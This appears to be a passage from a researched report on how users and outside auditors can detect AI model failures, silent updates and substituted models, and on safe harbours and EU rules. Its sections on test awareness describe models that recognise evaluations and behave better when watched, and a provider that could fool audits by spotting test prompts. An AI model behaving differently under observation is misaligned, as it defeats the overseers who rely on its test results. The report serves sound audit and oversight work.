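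This bug shows that a company team can search for a week and still miss something a single user can find. It does not support the theory of a general decline, because the complaints began about two weeks before the faulty release. On the evidence so far, most users did not experience a steady decline, although some had real faults to complain about. However, the main evidence against a decline comes from OpenAI's own tests.

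### Tools that help users find and report failures

Everyday algorithm auditing is researchers' term for users discovering a system's faults through normal use, as they did with GPT-4o. The people affected may notice things that experts overlook, but they often don't know how to test a suspicion or describe it usefully.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help with both. A user enters two prompts for an image generator and sees the results side by side. The site offers worked examples of harmful outputs and shows which topics other users have neglected. The user then fills in a form describing what is harmful about the images and to whom, and other users can discuss the report in a forum.

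In a three-week study, 45 students used the site to test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and submitted 164 reports. About 74% of the reports compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside much better ones of "Indian people".

That comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias. Image generators produce different pictures from the same prompt each time, so the next two batches might have shown the opposite. The student would have to repeat both prompts many times and, ideally, have someone rate the pictures without knowing which prompt produced them.

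The site's verification step doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how clearly the students wrote rather than how reliably the model produces images like those they reported. Deng and colleagues paid 84 people to read the reports, and on average about 80% agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful.

The worked examples helped people start but also narrowed what they looked for. Students who viewed more examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on what they had seen. Of the labels for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students from a single university will also miss problems that only other people would recognise. Ten professionals who test AI systems said they found the reports useful, though the study did not track whether anyone fixed a model because of them.

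Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested whether AI could make users better auditors. Each of 71 students spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping chatbot without help and 12 minutes doing so with AI programs that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. The average share of attacks that succeeded was 4.0% without the AI programs and 14.2% with them. Practice can't explain the difference, because about half the students had the AI help first. However, 35 students had no successful attacks in either session.

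The reports are harder to interpret. With AI help, their median length rose from 16 words to 52, but students submitted 150 of the 160 AI drafts unchanged. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the researchers counted only 51 as successful attacks. The two counts may be based on different definitions of failure, but several students also thought the AI reported too much. Even so, the type of failure the students recorded matched the AI's choice in 96% of the flagged cases.

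A company that receives such a report can't easily tell whether a person noticed the problem or just pressed a button. Keeping the student's first impression, written before the AI gives its view, would make this clearer. Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI for online shops. The professionals wanted to know which areas the students had tested, and to be able to rerun an attack after a fix.

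### Usage data that only the companies can check

AI companies also publish studies of their users' conversations, and these studies cover far more people than any set of donated records. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It has also estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, and OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, as Moore and colleagues note.

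These figures include the totals needed to calculate rates, which donated logs lack, and they don't depend on volunteers. But the company chooses the question and decides what counts as a sign of distress, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether its software classified them correctly. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, could report that almost two-fifths of the messages their software flagged as violent were false alarms.

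Anthropic's 400,000 sessions include the weeks when Claude Code performed worst. Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. It made this estimate by comparing users' tasks with freelance job adverts, so the figure measures what people asked the agent to do, not how well the agent did it. The same sessions might show when the agent began to read less code before editing it, and for how many users, but only Anthropic can run that analysis.

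## Scrutiny of AI models without the company's cooperation

Outsiders can't search Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, but they can reuse most of the methods that drivers and shoppers developed to audit platforms. AI models are easier to audit in one respect, because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, whereas a driver can't make Uber offer the same trip again.

### Shared chats and exported histories

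Shared chats are the closest equivalent to the Shipt workers' screenshots. Axios reported that when Claude seemed to get worse in spring 2026, users swapped prompts as well as anecdotes to work out what had changed. The prompts are more useful than the anecdotes because other people can rerun them.

But a chat is a less complete record than a Shipt screenshot, because the chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that users normally can't read. Three times in 2025, people using the chatbot Grok on X got a version with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Screenshots could show that Grok was behaving strangely, but not whether the model or its instructions had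 changed.

ChatGPT's memory causes a similar problem. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers opened three new ChatGPT accounts so that earlier chats couldn't affect the answers. They posed as a Republican voter on one account and a Democratic voter on another, both with memory on, and kept memory off on the third. Using new accounts was sensible because OpenAI doesn't disclose how ChatGPT selects what to remember. But with only one account per voter, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of politics from any other difference between the accounts.

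An exported chat history is the equivalent of the files that drivers got through access requests, and users can usually download it without legal help. They can't tell from it exactly which model they were talking to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies and found that none of the seven with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model it was running.

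The model can change in the middle of a conversation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that OpenAI was testing a system that could pass individual messages on sensitive topics to a different model. The Decoder reported that users had already spotted a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a model's answer is weak evidence in an audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three other models in a system prompt that they were Meta's Llama, and the models then usually gave that false name.

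### One prompt from many accounts

Synchronised tests carry over to chatbots particularly well. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites with the companies' APIs, the interfaces that developers pay to use. Their software opened a fresh chat in every session, waited until all were ready and sent them the same prompt within seconds. They ran each prompt five times.

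The websites scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs on average. The largest gap was on a test of whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the story is reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on the website, so an audit of the API alone would have badly underestimated how sycophantic it was for ordinary users.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not find the cause of the accuracy gap. They added publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to their API requests, but this hardly changed the gap. They also could not confirm that a website and its API were running the same model.

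Users who suspect a secret downgrade have difficulty confirming it. In an OpenAI forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one person suggested running the same benchmark on Codex through a subscription and through the API. They wrote that a lower score on the subscription "confirms that the model has been swapped out", but different settings or instructions could also lower the score.

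Auditors also have to allow for chance, because a chatbot picks each word partly at random and its calculations can vary slightly with the other requests the computer is processing. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question twice on the ChatGPT website, one answer was right and the other wrong about 9% of the time.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. If two people each ask once, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them gets a harmful answer, even though they are using the same model. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, auditors would need about 200 answers from each version of the model.

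Crowdsourced audits also need several answers from each account. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. One prompt asked for company recommendations. Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers that the researchers got through the API but only 35% of those that users got. Wang, Ho and Koyejo plausibly attribute such differences to personalisation. However, the later study, which two of them co-wrote, found gaps between websites and APIs even with personalisation off, so part of the difference may have had another cause.

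Repeating the prompt would help separate these explanations. Suppose 20 people ask for recommendations 20 times each, and Tesla appears in 35% of all the answers. If it appears about seven times for everyone, the differences between single answers are mostly chance. If seven people nearly always see Tesla and 13 never do, the answers depend on something about the accounts. The volunteers could then turn off memory and custom instructions and repeat the test. If the same split remained, the company might be running different versions of the model for different people.

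*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing some volunteers with AI agents that each play a detailed character. These agents should behave more like people than the simple scripts used in older sock puppet audits, but auditors would have to check them against real users. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave a model written profiles of imaginary users, its recommendations varied even more than the ones real users received. When they gave it past conversations instead, its recommendations varied less.

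### Finding a substituted model

Shipt's shoppers could calculate what the old formula would have paid, but AI companies don't publish a formula for correct answers, so auditors need something else to compare with. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can compare a hosting company's answers with those from their own copy. This lets them check whether a company that charges for one model is secretly using a cheaper one for some requests.

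*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that needs only the text of 200 answers. The auditor runs each answer through the genuine model and measures how surprising its words are:

Score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If the model's own answers to a question would have an average surprise of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, an answer with a surprise of 130 scores 3.75. Honest hosts also use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first estimates the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the number honest hosts could produce.

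The researchers mixed answers from cheaper models into genuine ones to see whether the test would detect them. When a tenth of the answers were substitutes, the test detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected one particular mixture, which contained answers from an older version of the same model, even with 400 answers. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in up to 6.9% of trials, so an auditor should repeat the test before accusing a host.

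Users can't download closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can only compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of whether two sets of answers, collected at different times, came from the same model. Somebody has to save the first set before the change, but few people think to do this until they become suspicious.

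Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes in AI models accessed through APIs. Some APIs return the probabilities that the model gave to several possible next words. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one word fragment in reply and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities to smooth out random variation. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that uses only text. The researchers monitored 189 model services for over four months and found at least 36 likely changes.

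The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It is also unavailable to most users, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

A dishonest company could also defeat these tests by recognising them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that answers familiar test questions with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one, much as Uber once gave Portland's regulators a fake version of its app. Fifty identical prompts arriving within seconds are easy to recognise. Volunteers could reword the prompt, but then any differences in the answers might come from the wording. Assigning the wordings to accounts at random would reduce this problem but require more answers.

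### Harm to other people and models without outside users

A Shipt shopper who lost pay had a record of the loss, but people harmed by an AI model may have no record of how it was used, because someone else was using it. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write emails to pensioners, the pensioners have the emails, but only the swindler and the AI company have the chat. Similarly, if a landlord asks a chatbot to rank tenants, only the landlord and the company have the chat. Neither the swindler nor the landlord has much reason to donate their chat history to an audit.

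Auditors can pose as swindlers to see whether the model helps, but companies' safety systems are built to detect such requests.

Crowdsourced audits are no use for models that a company runs only internally, because only employees could supply records of their use, and they would probably need the company's permission. Outsiders would have to rely on the company, its chosen evaluators, a regulator or a whistleblower. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI's staff used the models under controls similar to those for customers.

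### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

Even with a steady supply of conversations, auditors may not see the worst behaviour. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 5%, auditors need:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, n is about 30,000. A sample of that size would contain three failures on average. If software screened the sample and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, people would have to read about 300 chats to find the three failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the failure rate, auditors would need about 235,000 conversations with each version.

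The 202,590 ChatGPT conversations that people in four countries donated would count as only about 22,000 independent ones if each person's conversations are correlated at 0.05, as assumed for each Uber driver's trips.

Donated conversations are not a random sample. If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, and donors remove nine out of ten of the conversations containing it, perhaps because they are embarrassing, 30,000 donated conversations would have only a 26% chance of including one.

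Auditors don't need a random sample to find failures that users notice. According to Wang, Baumann and colleagues, people send ChatGPT billions of prompts a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts happens at least 100,000 times daily. If users have somewhere to report it, their reports may reveal it long before a random sample does. Random sampling matters more for finding failures that users can't recognise, such as a subtle security flaw in code, and for estimating how common a failure is.

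### Whether outside queries are enough

Records of real use have a major advantage over tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In a system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. His prediction is a guess, but the increase OpenAI reported makes good test results less reassuring.

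Donated chats show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the people who donate them, such as someone who wanted help with a tax return, weren't testing it at the time. Synchronised tests have less of this advantage, since a model may well recognise a standard benchmark question when a volunteer pastes it in. Companies can also study real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on the company's own Codex traffic. Donated chats let people outside the company check such findings.

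In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than send questions and read answers. With access to a model's internal workings, they can search more efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave, study how it reaches its answers and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. They can also use company documents to decide what to test. Auditors could collect 30,000 ordinary conversations and still miss misbehavior that only one particular phrase triggers.

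*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* replied later that year that query access is the necessary minimum, because it provides evidence about the system itself and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also says that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong now that researchers have measured differences between API and website results, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

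Even an auditor with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could have missed the cause of Grok's strange behaviour in 2025 without also seeing its system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies let outsiders confirm that the system customers use is the one described in its safety report.

Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone are not enough to show that a model is safe. Queries can prove that a failure exists or that answers have changed, but finding no failures is weak evidence of safety when the model may detect that it is being tested.

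### Usage terms and safe harbours

People who test a chatbot can lose their accounts. Companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that terms may also forbid the browser automation they used. Volunteers who paste prompts by hand might avoid that rule. Sandvig and colleagues similarly thought in 2014 that hired testers were legally safer than scripts.

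Of the nine companies, only Cohere mentions benchmarking directly in its terms. Abraham and Bucknall count five others as restricting it because their terms restrict the use of their services for competing products, but this overstates the problem for ordinary users. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but OpenAI is a direct competitor. A group of patients checking medical advice would not be competing with these companies, though a cautious lawyer might still advise them to ask permission first.

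In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise voluntarily not to take legal action against people, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith and disclosing flaws responsibly. They also argued that the company should not be the only judge of what counts as good faith. None of the seven leading developers they studied offered full protection.

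In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues also proposed a shared system for reporting flaws. Testers would fill in a standard report, and a central body would pass it to every company whose models might have the same flaw. This would suit crowdsourced audits, since volunteers who find a dangerous answer in one chatbot rarely have time to contact the makers of all the others.

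In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made agreement that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, it is voluntary and also covers research into safety and unexpected behaviour. It is unclear how many leading AI developers have adopted it. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

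In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall were still calling for regulators to create a safe harbour. They suggest possible conditions for testers: publishing their methods, having no commercial aim and notifying the company within a fixed period. A users' group could meet these conditions, but if it had to give notice before a synchronised test, the company could prepare.

### Why companies limit access

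Companies have good reasons for some of their limits. Researchers have worked out hidden details of models, including part of their internal structure, from the same probabilities that make change detection so cheap. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then restricted related features. The same information could help a competitor copy a model.

The risk of misuse is greater with AI models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company can't easily tell a volunteer who asks for an attack program as a test from a criminal who wants to use one. Privacy is the strongest objection to handing over 30,000 random conversations, since most of the people in them would never have agreed to share them.

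These reasons justify careful vetting of anyone who wants a model's weights, a version without safeguards or other people's chats, but not closing the account of someone who asks an ordinary question 20 times and publishes the answers. A company could let independent auditors draw a random sample of private chats and read it on the company's own computers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may eventually give approved researchers something similar for ChatGPT.

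### What the EU code requires

The EU relies mainly on outside experts to check the most advanced models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Its drafters considered dropping independent external evaluation but kept it as a requirement, according to *European Union Publishes Its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

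The company appoints the evaluators, so this scrutiny still depends on its cooperation. OpenAI already publishes outside evaluations of GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The code gives users no right to run their own tests or choose what the evaluators look for.

A company can skip the external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator or its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't follow the code can try to show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

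Users' tests could still help the Commission, particularly when a company claims the "similarly safe" exemption. That claim rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models that score equally when tested through their APIs may behave quite differently on the websites people use.
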